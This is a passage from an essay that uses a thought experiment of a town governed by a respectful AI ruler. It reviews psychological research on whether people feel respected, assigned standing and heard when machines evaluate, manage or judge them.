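Language could be another problem. The five cantons with the weakest rights are all mainly French- or Italian-speaking. Frey and Stutzer allowed for a difference in satisfaction shared by everyone in those cantons, but not for one specific to foreigners. If migrants from France, Italy or Portugal settle in more easily there than in German-speaking cantons, foreigners will look comparatively better off where rights are weak, regardless of how much the rights matter. Citizenship is also partly a choice, and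 the foreigners who care most about voting may be the most likely to naturalise and leave the comparison group.

Even if the extra gain is real, what it shows about the ruler is unclear. It could be the pleasure of having some control, of belonging to a community that asks for one's opinion, or of having a status that the neighbours lack, as in Shklar's history. A universal right could not supply that last pleasure. Frey and Stutzer also assume that foreigners get nothing from rights they don't have, but those rights might make them feel worse. Foreigners' satisfaction hardly differed between weak-rights and strong-rights cantons. They may not mind being left out, or better government and a sharper sense of exclusion may have roughly cancelled out.

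The exclusion of foreigners is also a decision by the people they live among. *Enfranchising Foreigners* (2019) examines 35 Swiss cantonal referendums on whether to give foreigners the vote, and finds evidence that perceived cultural and economic threats made voters less willing to do so. A foreigner who loses such a referendum learns that most voters in her canton chose to exclude her. In the town ruled by an AI, nobody voted to exclude the cleaner while keeping a vote for themselves.

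### Losing the vote and never having had it

Whether people resent having no say probably depends on what they compare it with. In *Referent cognitions theory*, Van den Bos and Van Prooijen (2001) report two experiments in which reactions to having or lacking voice depended on how close the point of comparison was. Someone who voted in her town's last election can make a very close comparison, with her own position a year earlier. She may take the loss of her vote as a demotion even though all her neighbours lost theirs too. If her grandmother belonged to a group that had to fight for the vote, she has a further reason to think that people lose it when others stop counting them as equals.

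Having no say might be less insulting to a citizen who voted to install the ruler, since she gave up her power rather than having it taken. Viehoff says that when a husband makes all the decisions, the arrangement may be harmless if his wife doesn't care and could take equal control whenever she wanted, but that they aren't equals if she couldn't. Once the ruler can't be removed, the citizen is like the wife who can't take equal control, however willingly she voted.

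A foreign resident who never had the vote used to live among people who did, and under the ruler they lack it too. If only relative position mattered, she would have moved up without gaining any power. In Van Prooijen and Ståhl's experiments, participants denied a voice along with others scored about 1.4 points higher than those denied one alone. The citizens move the other way, from being heard when others are not to being denied a voice along with them, which scored 0.67 points lower in the first experiment and 1.43 lower in the second. The participants never moved between conditions, and they lacked a voice rather than a vote, so the figures are at best a guide to direction. But they suggest that an average for the whole town could hide that the ruler had pleased its outsiders and offended its citizens.

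People who had lived under a king or a distant ministry would have no vote to lose either. For them, a ruler that listens to everyone and answers each objection would be a clear improvement, and they might well see its hearings as recognition of their standing.

The reactions of residents born under the ruler are harder to predict. Nobody will have taken the vote from them, and their neighbours will have no more say than they do. If the vote marks standing only by convention, the town could develop other marks of full membership, such as serving on a rescue crew or speaking at the annual hearing. But the young may still hear about elections from their parents, or visit a town that votes on its own hospital and wonder why theirs can't. They are less likely to feel slighted if they know little about such places. The town's acceptance of the ruler could therefore rise as its former voters died,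 without any change in how the ruler treated anyone.

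## Whether a machine's treatment of people can tell them where they stand

Residents who don't mind lacking a vote may still judge their standing by how the ruler treats them. The night cleaner gets a courteous hearing and a personal reply about the hospital. But nobody in the town had any part in this, so she could reasonably wonder what it shows about the town's opinion of her.

### Why treatment by an authority is news

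The relational model assumes that an authority speaks for its group. If it does, a resident who meets a rude clerk in her own town hall has some reason to think that her neighbours look down on her, whereas a rude clerk in a distant city is merely unpleasant.

Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998) tested this idea by varying which group an authority represented in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*. In their first experiment, 117 students at the University of California, Berkeley, took a test of how well they read other people. A graduate student marked the test. The students had seen her in a video, wearing a sweatshirt from either Berkeley or Stanford, a rival university. She either marked every page and offered to discuss the answers later, or looked at one page and said "I don't have time for this." The students then rated how much they felt other people respected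 and admired them.

| University the marker represented | Felt respect after good treatment (7-point scale) | Felt respect after bad treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The students' own | 5.36 | 4.64 |
| The rival | 4.70 | 4.96 |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Students gave the rude marker low ratings whichever university she represented, so they noticed the rudeness. But it affected how respected they felt only when she came from their own university. Her treatment of them had no detectable effect on their self-esteem.

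The second experiment came closer to testing a machine. Students did office tasks on a computer and exchanged messages with an unseen supervisor, whose replies the researchers had written in advance, including typing errors. Eight students asked him questions such as "Are you a real human being?", which the prepared replies didn't cover, so Smith and colleagues left these students out of the analysis. Among the other 121, those who got a poor result from their own university's supervisor felt more respected if he had been polite (5.85 against 5.25). Those who got one from the rival university's supervisor felt more respected if he had been rude (6.30 against 5.41). Perhaps people find it easy to dismiss an outsider's bad opinion, or even react against it.

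So automatic messages can affect how respected people feel when they think a human sent them. The experiment can't show whether the same messages would affect people who know a machine sent them, because the researchers excluded anyone who seemed to suspect it.

The effect also depends on how much a person cares about the group. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, surveyed employees of a public-sector organisation and analysed 221 conflicts with supervisors of a different ethnic background. Among employees who identified strongly with the organisation, perceived fairness depended mostly on the supervisor's neutrality, goodwill and respect (a standardised coefficient of .81) and little on the outcome (.17). Among those who identified weakly, the coefficients were .59 and .40.

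In the earlier sum, k recorded whether the ruler's respect counts as the community's. These results suggest that it depends on the residents as well as on the machine, and would be lower in a town that people cared little about. But even employees with little attachment to the organisation gave a lot of weight to how their supervisor treated them. Some of the appeal of good treatment may therefore have nothing to do with news about standing, and a machine could keep that part. (Only 29 percent of the employees returned the survey, and many of those who did were still angry about the conflict.)

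Huo and Binning (2008) note that researchers have used "respect" to mean respectful treatment, liking, and a judgment of someone's worth. Only the last is close to standing, which Huo et al. (2010) trace to the collective opinions of the group. A machine can obviously treat people respectfully, but its treatment of a person can tell her where she stands only if it is connected in some way to what the group thinks of her. The machine itself doesn't need to think well of her, and whether it could is disputed.

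### Member, delegate or public marker

A machine's treatment of people could be connected to the group's opinion in three ways. The machine could be a member of the group, a delegate of humans whose regard it passes on, or a public marker that other people read.

Human leaders usually qualify to lead a group by being members of it. In *A Social Identity Model of Leadership Effectiveness in Organizations*, van Knippenberg and Hogg argue that leaders ask followers, as fellow members, to exert themselves for the collective. People who identify with a group follow a leader more readily if she is representative of it. An AI could be representative of a town in some ways, such as knowing the local history, speaking in the local manner and sharing the town's views on caring for the old. But it has never needed a hospital and will never have to make the longer drive to the new one. A sweatshirt was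 enough to make the marker at Berkeley one of the group, but she was already a student like the people she marked.

Even if residents accepted the AI as one of them, they might learn little from its respect about where they stand with the group. A family may count its dog as a member, but people don't judge their own standing in the family by whether the dog likes them. The way one member treats a person is evidence of that person's standing if it tends to reflect what the other members think.

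Suppose the cleaner thinks it 50 percent likely that her neighbours regard her as a full member of the town. A mayor who shares the town's attitudes would treat her respectfully 90 percent of the time if they do and 40 percent of the time if they don't (these numbers are invented). After respectful treatment by the mayor, the probability that her neighbours regard her as a full member is:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

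The respectful ruler would treat her well in either case, so both conditional probabilities are 1 and her estimate stays at 50 percent. This is a serious problem for the membership route, because the more reliably the ruler respects everyone, the less people can learn from its respect about what the town thinks of them. She might still value the ruler's own good opinion, if it has one, but she wouldn't have learned anything about her neighbours.

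If a machine acts only as a delegate, we don't need to know what it thinks, because it passes on the regard of the people it acts for. When a school writes to the parents of a child who has won a prize, nobody minds that a computer printed the letter, because the teachers chose the child. This works only if some humans hold that regard and the machine's message depends on it. If the teachers had chosen another child, the computer would have printed a different letter.

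An AI that answers to no one has trouble meeting the second condition. Its courtesy may express what its founders felt about the townspeople, but it would continue unchanged if everyone in town came to despise the cleaner. The ruler could choose to act as a delegate by asking residents what they think of one another and passing it on. To do this faithfully, it would have to convey any contempt it found, and it couldn't do that and remain respectful. If it passed on only the compliments, people who received none would soon realize that others had nothing good to say about them. So the ruler can be both a faithful delegate and respectful only in a town whose residents already respect one another.

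A public marker of standing does not require membership or a person behind it. A chess player's rating comes from a formula, yet other players treat her differently because of it. Public markers are therefore the most promising way for an AI beyond human control to show people where they stand. They also avoid the problem in the calculation above, because a marker can change a person's standing as well as report it. If the ruler answers a cleaner's objection in public as fully as it answers a surgeon's, the cleaner's neighbours may start to treat her as an equal, whatever they thought of her before.

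The ruler's treatment of people can show them where they stand only if others know about it. A long private conversation with the ruler might be pleasant, but it can't affect what the neighbours think unless they hear about it. If the ruler treats everyone alike, a resident can't learn how she ranks from it either. She could still learn that she is a full member, as long as people remember being treated unequally, for instance by a council that ignored cleaners.

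Residents also have to take the ruler's treatment of them as a guide to how they should treat one another, and they are more likely to do so if they already accept its authority. The relational model was supposed to explain that acceptance. When the ruler's treatment serves as a public marker of standing, acceptance and standing support each other, much as money keeps its value because everyone expects everyone else to take it. An established ruler could benefit from this for generations, though it could also lose that support without changing its behaviour, and a new ruler couldn't count on having it.

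### Workers who expect a machine boss to lower their status

Research on how people react to real or imagined machine authorities comes mostly from workplaces. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2023) ran five studies of how having an algorithm as a manager affects a person's status, which they define as the extent to which others respect or admire that person. They preregistered all five studies, recording their plans before collecting data.

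| What American participants rated (7-point scale) | Human manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Status in others' eyes in their own job, now and if an AI replaced their boss (229 full-time workers) | 5.14 | 4.67 |
| Status in others' eyes in a remote data job (203 people) | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| Status in others' eyes after a new person or a new AI replaced their boss (203 people) | 4.21 | 3.92 |
| Their own opinion of their status, or a colleague's, in a data job (802 people) | 4.09 | 3.69 |
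| Status in a company's eyes after working for it (202 people) | 3.63 | 3.17 |

The gap in the first study is modest, at 0.35 standard deviations. Some of it may be dislike of change, because the study compared people's actual job with an imagined one. The third study avoided this problem by giving everyone a new boss, either human or AI. The gap shrank to 0.29 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053). The larger fourth study found a clear gap of 0.40.

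In the first three studies, participants predicted what other people would think of them, so they were treating the algorithm as a public marker. The fifth study is closer to the delegate route. Participants invented names for a coffee shop on behalf of a consulting company, and a manager commented on their ideas and scored them for a possible one-dollar bonus. The manager was always GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, but half the participants thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an algorithm thought the company saw them as lower in status.

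Everyone in that study had the same manager, so the gap must come from what people believed about it. Working for the algorithm didn't correct that belief, since the gap was 0.42 points beforehand and 0.46 points afterwards, even though the difference in how much people trusted their manager was no longer clear by then.

A machine boss didn't put everyone off, however. In the second study, 51 percent of participants chose to see advertisements for jobs under an algorithm rather than a human. Jago and colleagues suggest that some were just curious. The loss of status that workers expected in the first study also seemed somewhat smaller among those who attributed feelings and intentions to algorithms. That would fit the membership route, since such people may think of the machine as somebody, but the result depended on which questions the researchers used to measure status.

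Jago and colleagues think that people expect low status because management by a machine signals simple work. People assume that algorithms can't handle unusual cases, so they infer that a job an algorithm can supervise is routine, and routine work earns little admiration. In the third study, the belief that others would see the job as simple statistically accounted for 0.28 of the 0.29-point gap. In the fourth, a similar belief accounted for 0.18 of the 0.24-point gap when people rated themselves and 0.34 of the 0.48-point gap when they rated a colleague.

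On these figures, having a machine manager would hardly lower status if people stopped associating machine managers with simple work. But participants rated simplicity and status in the same session, and Jago and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run the other way. Someone who already thinks a job is lowly may conclude that it must be simple.

If the explanation is right, it doesn't easily apply to an AI that rules everyone. The surgeon and the cleaner both live under the same AI, so living under it can't be a sign that the cleaner's work is simpler than the surgeon's. People in other towns might still infer that any place a machine can run must be a simple one. But governing is visibly complicated, and a ruler that settles the budget, a feud between two families and the future of the hospital gives people good reason to stop thinking that machines manage only routine matters.

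Jago and colleagues expect the effect to weaken for very complex work, such as medicine, or for algorithms that people know to be very sophisticated. They ran their fifth study before ChatGPT was released, and they note that familiarity with such systems may have changed people's reactions. But extremely capable machines could also lower people's status by making human skill look dispensable, and surgeons might then have more status to lose than cleaners.

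Status in this sense also differs from standing in the relational model's sense, which is a matter of membership. Everyone in a town can be a full member at once, but admiration is comparative, since not everyone can be admired more than average. A cleaner with a low-status job can still be sure she belongs. Most of the ratings in these studies concern admiration, so they don't show that people under a machine feel any less like members.

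In the fifth study, participants rated how far the company had treated them politely and with dignity and respect, which is a closer measure of standing. Those who knew their manager was an algorithm gave lower ratings (4.95 against 5.49). Jago and colleagues did not measure perceived simplicity in that study, so it may not explain the gap. Participants could also have thought that a company that really valued them would have paid someone to read their ideas. If so, the gap might persist even when everybody knows that machines can do difficult work.

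A machine's judgments may also affect how people treat each other. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) describes a field experiment in which about 1,000 online workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. Either an algorithm or a person guided and evaluated each worker. The researchers then asked the workers for advice to pass on to other workers. Those under the algorithm gave about 20 percent less advice, and worse advice, though their slogans were about as good.

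If something similar happened in the town, residents might become less helpful to one another, and a resident whose neighbours don't help her has a direct reason to doubt her standing. Two other findings suggest ways to limit this. In a survey of transport and logistics workers, regular contact with colleagues protected against the effect. And in an experiment with imagined workplaces, people became less willing to help when an algorithm was involved in evaluating performance, even if a human manager was in charge of the evaluation, but not when it was involved in planning work. So a ruler that graded bus drivers might make people less helpful, while timetabling the buses might not.

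### People who feel that a machine has not looked at them

*What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024) examines disrespect more directly, in four studies of job interviews and performance reviews with ratings on five-point scales.

The first study surveyed 197 Americans who had recently had a job interview. Those interviewed by an AI rated their treatment as less respectful than those interviewed by a human over video (3.91 against 4.61). Companies that use AI interviewers may differ from other companies, so the second study recruited people whose interview had both AI and human evaluators and randomly assigned them to recall one or the other. The gap narrowed only to half a point (3.80 against 4.30).

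In the third study, 403 people imagined that an algorithm or a manager had written a performance report, either about them or about an employee called Jason. They rated the algorithm's report nearly a full point less respectful, whoever it was about. Bystanders also see disrespect in machine evaluation, so wounded pride isn't the only reason people object to it. This matters if a machine's treatment of people is meant to show others where they stand. The ruler might reply to the cleaner to show that she counts, but a neighbour who reads the reply might pity her for getting an answer from a machine.

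The fourth study was designed to find the reason. Participants imagined being reviewed by either an AI or a senior vice-president who was not their supervisor and who compared everyone in the company. They again rated the AI's review as less respectful (3.04 against 3.49), but not clearly more biased. They also thought the AI took less account of their individual characteristics (2.74 against 3.23), and this belief statistically accounted for 0.32 of the 0.45-point gap in respect. Across all four studies, using an AI reduced perceived respect about twice as much as it reduced perceived freedom from bias.

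This is fairly encouraging for the respectful ruler, which answers each resident's own points and so gives the kind of attention people thought was missing. If individual consideration explains 0.32 of the 0.45 points, supplying it would leave a gap of only 0.13. But the two ratings were closely correlated (.72), so this calculation, like the earlier adjustments for felt control and relational ratings, may overstate how much of the gap consideration explains.

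It's also worth noticing how little the participants knew. The scenario said that an AI or a vice-president had done the review and gave no details of how. They evidently assumed that a busy executive with a whole company to assess would pay more attention to them as individuals than software would. The ruler could challenge that assumption by showing what it had noticed about someone, but the assumption may be stubborn. (The next section looks at whether people feel heard by an AI that does respond to them.)

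Considering people individually can also conflict with neutrality. A woman who wants her dying father close to home may see a single threshold for every small hospital as a refusal to consider her case. A human official faces the same conflict, but people may be more willing to believe that the official hesitated over her case before applying the rule.

### Whether machines insult more easily than they honour

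Suppose the ruler gives the cleaner good news one month and bad news the next. If a machine's approval means little to people but its rejection hurts as much as a human's, she could feel worse than she would under a human who made the same two decisions.

*AI Decision Making with Dignity* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence of this pattern. The researchers asked 446 working adults in North America to imagine a manager or an AI deciding for or against them in hiring, firing, promotion, training, bonuses and the allocation of work. The scenarios mentioned no courtesy or rudeness, so participants had to judge their treatment from the decision and who made it.

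| Decision | Felt respectful treatment (5-point scale) | Feeling treated like an object or machine (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, by a human | 3.88 | 2.53 |
| Favourable, by an AI | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| Unfavourable, by a human | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| Unfavourable, by an AI | 2.92 | 3.62 |

People felt 0.82 points more respected after good news from a human than after bad news from a human. For an AI, the difference was 0.37 points. After good news, people felt clearly more respected by the human than by the AI, but after bad news the two ratings were too close to tell apart. Similarly, Yalcin and colleagues found in 2022 that favourable decisions pleased people less when an algorithm had made them.

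The machine's approval was worth less than a human's, while its rejection was about as bad. That looks like an asymmetry, but an AI's decisions, good or bad, may just be weaker signs of where a person stands. None of the scenarios involved a neutral decision, so we can't tell whether a rating of 2.92 reflects an insult or merely the absence of a compliment. Bankins and colleagues also compared the four groups in pairs, without testing whether the gap after good news was larger than the gap after bad news.

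Some participants thought that an AI's treatment of them showed nothing about their standing. In about 13 percent of the themes that the researchers identified in comments on AI decisions, people said they felt neither respected nor disrespected, or that the decision was neither fair nor unfair, compared with 2 or 3 percent for human decisions. One participant thought it "impossible" for an AI to be respectful or disrespectful. For people like this, k is 0, and the ruler can neither honour nor insult them.

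The right-hand column is harder to explain that way. People felt more like objects when an AI approved them than when a human rejected them (3.42 against 3.05). A machine that conveyed nothing should not make people feel like objects, and good news did little to reduce the feeling.

The insult may come from the employer, who decided that software was good enough for these workers. That choice can express a low opinion of them even if the software has no opinions. Honouring workers through software is harder than insulting them through neglect, because honouring a person takes somebody who has noticed her and thinks well of her. If an AI sorts a thousand files and no human reads any of them, there may be no such person.

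This explanation implies that a ruler that answers to no one is less able than a company's AI to convey anyone's esteem or neglect. No manager is using it to avoid meeting the cleaner, and it treats the surgeon the same way it treats her. Whoever installed the ruler might have insulted the town by doing so, but those people may be long dead.

But a machine can hurt people even when they don't think there is a human behind it. Psychologists study exclusion with Cyberball, an online game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Even a few minutes of this lowers people's ratings of their belonging, control, self-esteem and sense of meaningful existence. Zadro and colleagues (2004), in *How low can you go*, tried to make the experience harmless by convincing participants that they were playing against a computer. Being excluded still hurt them to a comparable degree.

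The relational model doesn't predict this, because the computer represented no group and its behaviour gave no information about anyone's standing. People also feel no less hurt when members of a group they despise exclude them from the same game than when members of their own group do. The hurt seems to be a reflex that comes before any thought about who is excluding them. The control model could also explain part of the result, since exclusion lowers people's sense of control.

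At Berkeley, by contrast, rudeness from the rival university didn't make students feel less respected. That experiment asked students what they believed others thought of them, while the Cyberball studies ask how people feel just after being left out. Perhaps almost anything, including a computer, can cause the immediate hurt, but people's beliefs about their standing change only when the source speaks for their group. If the ruler left the cleaner's street off the list of speakers, she might feel slighted at once, then stop minding when she learned it was a clerical error.

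Cyberball also doesn't show that machines can *only* hurt. Experimenters compare excluded players with included ones, and a gap between them could arise partly because it feels good when a computer throws the ball. A better test of the asymmetry would ask people how much their neighbours respect them, before and after an AI or a respected local person praised them, slighted them or treated them neutrally. Suppose the local person's praise raised the rating by 1 point and a slight lowered it by 1. If the AI's praise and slights moved it by 0.4 points each, the AI would simply have a weaker effect in both directions. If its praise raised the rating by 0.3 points and its slights lowered it by 0.8, a machine's slights would affect people's sense of their standing more than its praise does.

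The evidence that a machine's approval counts for less than a human's is currently stronger than the evidence that its insults count for more. The respectful ruler never means to insult anyone, so the weakness of its approval is probably the bigger problem. It could partly solve this by letting residents award honours. If the town wanted to thank the cleaner for thirty years of night shifts, the ruler could organise the vote and book the hall, and her neighbours could choose her and hand her the medal.

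## Being heard by a machine

Most of the evidence that people value a hearing comes from experiments in which a human listened. The residents of the hospital town would put their case to an AI, and some might feel that nobody was listening. If so, the hearings would lose much of their value, even if the AI paid close attention to what people said.

### A bail hearing before an algorithm

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how Americans judge machine hearings. In their first experiment, run in September 2020, about 1,700 people read about a man who loses a case. Depending on the version, he is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, is denied bail on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

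The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm also assessed his credibility and emotions. The reasoning behind the decision either followed a flowchart that anyone could check, which the researchers call interpretable, or was too complex to describe in simple terms.

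Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure on a seven-point scale. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing and an interpretable decision each added about 0.3 points. The gap between human and machine was not detectably larger when the decision concerned a prison sentence than when it concerned a camera.

In this first experiment, a hearing added less before an algorithm (0.13 points) than before a human (0.47), but the difference could have been due to chance. To check, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case.

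| How the bail decision was made | Fairness with a human judge (7-point scale) | Fairness with an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Without a hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| With a hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing before the algorithm was worth about two thirds as much as one before a human, and the difference could have been due to chance. So people do see some value in a hearing before a machine.

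An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored no worse than a human who did neither. But when both held hearings, the algorithm scored 0.65 points lower than the human, a slightly wider gap than when neither held one. The ruler's hearings might therefore satisfy a town whose old council closed things without asking anyone, but they would look less impressive to a town whose council used to listen.

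A machine hearing could be worth more than these figures suggest. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, which dilutes its measured effect. The algorithm also never replied to him, whereas the respectful ruler answers each resident's points. On the other hand, John spoke before the decision, so his hearing gave him informational influence as well as voice. Participants were also rating a stranger's treatment, and people may feel differently about their own.

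Chen and colleagues examined why people thought the algorithm was less fair. They asked participants whether John felt he had a good opportunity to speak, whether the decision-maker understood his perspective and considered all the relevant facts, and how often its decisions were correct. Doubts about voice statistically accounted for only 2 percent of the fairness gap, compared with 12 percent for understanding, 27 percent for thoroughness and 29 percent for accuracy. They conclude that "hard" factors such as accuracy matter more than distinctively human ones, so a machine with a better record could eventually seem at least as fair as a judge.

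I'm not convinced that thoroughness belongs with the hard factors. A judge who weighs all the relevant facts is giving the case consideration, which the relational model treats as a sign of goodwill. Adding understanding to thoroughness gives 39 percent, so doubts about consideration explain more of the gap than doubts about accuracy do. (All these shares depend on an assumption that Chen and colleagues call strong and impossible to verify, and they have the same weakness as the earlier adjustments for felt control.)

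Participants also doubted the algorithm's accuracy, although they had read that it was accurate. The ruler probably couldn't remove such doubts by announcing how accurate it was, and would have to let people see its results.

### What happens when people know that an AI is replying

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave each person a reply from either a human or an AI. They also varied whether the reply appeared to come from a human or an AI.

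AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones. But people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply, whether or not one had. Psychologists call this second finding the label effect.

The two effects seem to have been about equally large. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reviews the experiment and reports that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate. That comparison is the most relevant to the ruler, since everybody would know it was an AI. These results suggest that residents would feel only as heard by the ruler as by a human stranger, even though it wrote better replies.

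Later work has found the same label effect. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which an AI wrote every reply and only the labels differed. People found the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but this effect shrank the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. A human official can therefore also seem less empathetic if residents think that a machine drafts her letters.

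In their own experiments, Wenger and colleagues labelled every reply truthfully and let people choose who would answer them. Participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", read a reply from that source, and rated it. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

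| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Choices that went to a human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 online participants | Undergraduate research assistants | 57% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 196 students | Undergraduate research assistants | 58% | 0.84 (feeling heard) |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and others picked for their empathy | 62% | 0.21 (feeling heard) |

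A fourth study used people's own experiences instead of imagined ones. Wenger and colleagues conclude from the four studies that people prefer to receive empathy from humans but feel more heard by the AI when they choose it.

In these experiments, an honest label no longer cancelled the AI's advantage. Either the penalty had shrunk or the AI's replies were further ahead of the human ones, and the studies can't show which because they used no false labels. The AI's lead was much smaller over the crisis responders, so the quality of the human listener matters. People also rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's ratings came from moments when they were willing to try it.

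These results resemble the earlier distinction between choosing a procedure in advance and judging it afterwards. A town voting on whether to install the ruler might reject it because people want a human to listen to them, but the same people might feel well heard after living under it for a year.

Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, and they felt more heard when they thought the responder had tried hard. But an AI can produce a long, careful reply with very little effort. People who infer effort from such a reply make the same mistake as people who take an AI's courtesy as proof of its good intentions.

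*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) offers two reasons why AI support can work so well. Its six studies, with a total of 3,341 participants, covered support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People were less afraid that an AI would think badly of them, which made them feel better. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so it exceeded their expectations more easily, and they then rated its support as more effective.

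Neither advantage would necessarily help the respectful ruler. Raveendhran and Foulk argue that people don't fear an AI's judgment because they don't think it has any social motive to judge them. That makes sense when the AI only offers comfort, but a resident who tells the ruler that she can't afford the drive to the larger hospital is talking to the AI that decides her taxes, her permits and her father's care. She has good reason to worry about what it will conclude, even if it feels no contempt for her. Low expectations might not last either, and Raveendhran and Foulk warn that their results could change as people gain experience with AI.

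A more basic difference is that "feeling heard" in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues meant feeling comforted, cared for and validated by someone who, unlike a ruler, had no decision to make. A woman might find the ruler's reply about her dying father very kind and still be furious that it was closing the hospital.

### Being heard and hearing others

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied people who had just lost a vote. They recruited 181 participants online in the United States, who voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for domestic job applicants. After each vote, the researchers gave every participant a simulated result in which the majority had voted the other way.

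The experiment separated being heard from hearing others. About half the participants had earlier spent around 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. Whether or not they had been interviewed, about half saw an interactive display before they learned the result. It showed other people as figures arranged by their level of support for the proposal, which an AI had predicted from their interviews. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each with low, middle and high predicted support, and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences.

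| Effect compared with having neither, in standard deviations | AI interview | Display of others' experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 0.51 | 0.29 (p = .06) |
| Trusted the outcome | No clear effect | 0.71 |
| Understood how the decision came about | No clear effect | 0.77 |
| Willing to go along with it | No clear effect | 0.34 (p = .06) |

The interview made people feel heard but did not detectably increase their trust in the outcome. Hearing from others increased trust much more than it increased the feeling of being heard. This counts against the expectation that the ruler's private hearings would win acceptance, because feeling heard did not lead people to accept a loss.

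However, this experiment could understate the effect of a hearing. The AI interviewer had no say in the result, whereas the listener in the town also makes the decision. Participants may therefore have seen no reason to trust the decision more because the interviewer had listened. Each of the four groups also had fewer than 50 people, so a modest effect of the interview on trust would have been easy to miss.

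The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they reacted worse when they lost. That looks like the frustration effect. One interviewed participant said that when a vote went the right way, "they must have listened", but that a loss would not have felt like being heard. The respectful ruler invites everyone to speak, so its residents would be more like the interviewed participants, for whom the display did less.

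It also isn't clear which part of the display produced the trust. It gave people stories from the other side and showed them that many others seemed to disagree with them. In follow-up interviews, some participants who had not seen the display called the process a "black box" or suspected that someone had rigged it, while one who had seen the display valued knowing how people voted. The ruler holds no votes, so it has no majority to show. It could still play the cleaner a recording of someone whose brother died because the small hospital had no specialist on duty, and that might help her understand the closure better. But she might also ask why a ruler that cared so much about other people's experiences didn't let them vote.

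Participants generally wanted AI to collect and summarise people's views, not to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high. Those who accepted losing believed that a majority had outvoted them, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how people would react if the AI itself decided against them.

### Letting people correct the machine's summary

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit organisation that administers private dispute resolution, has put the idea of feeling heard into a working system. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that can be settled on documents alone. As American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes it, a case goes through four steps:

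1. Both parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The AI sets out the case as a whole, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues. The parties comment on this for a human arbitrator.
3. The AI analyses the key issues. The arbitrator reviews and edits its work, which the parties don't see.
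4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it, and the parties see only the final version.

Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association explains the reason for the first step in the association's podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The AI tells each party what it understood and in effect asks whether it got that right. McCormack points to research showing that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they feel heard, and adds that judges have too many cases to give this kind of feedback. Her colleague Frank Rossi was struck by the thought that an AI might listen better than a person because it isn't distracted by things like dinner.

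An accurate summary is better evidence of listening than a thank-you. An official who daydreamed through a hearing can still thank everyone for coming, but he can't restate their arguments. If the ruler summarised the nurse's remark about the flooded road as a complaint about road maintenance, she could correct the summary, and the ruler could then change its estimate of ambulance times. A right to correct the record therefore gives people a little process control.

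But the summary shows only attention, not how much weight the AI gave an argument. The parties to an arbitration can check that the AI understood an argument, but they can't see how it used the argument in its analysis or draft award. The ruler could go further by showing the nurse its estimate with and without the flooding. She would then know how much her point changed the estimate, even if the hospital still closed.

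The association reports that, in early results, cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less. These figures don't test McCormack's expectation that parties will value being understood. A test could compare losing parties with losers in similar cases under ordinary arbitration, looking at how they rated the process and how often they complied voluntarily.

Even good results on those measures would not show that people accept a machine that decides alone. A builder who loses can tell herself that an experienced arbitrator read the file and took responsibility for the award. She might accept it because of the AI's careful summary, the human's judgment, or both. Both parties must also agree to use the system, so people who distrust it can insist on ordinary arbitration, but the town's residents have no such alternative.

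The human may add less than expected. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice labelled as coming from a human and an AI together as no more empathetic than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. Both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled as human. But a doctor who uses AI to write advice differs from an arbitrator who can reject an AI's draft. A proper test would keep the process the same, including the chance to correct the summary, and randomly vary whether the AI or a human issued the award.

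### Whether the label effect would last

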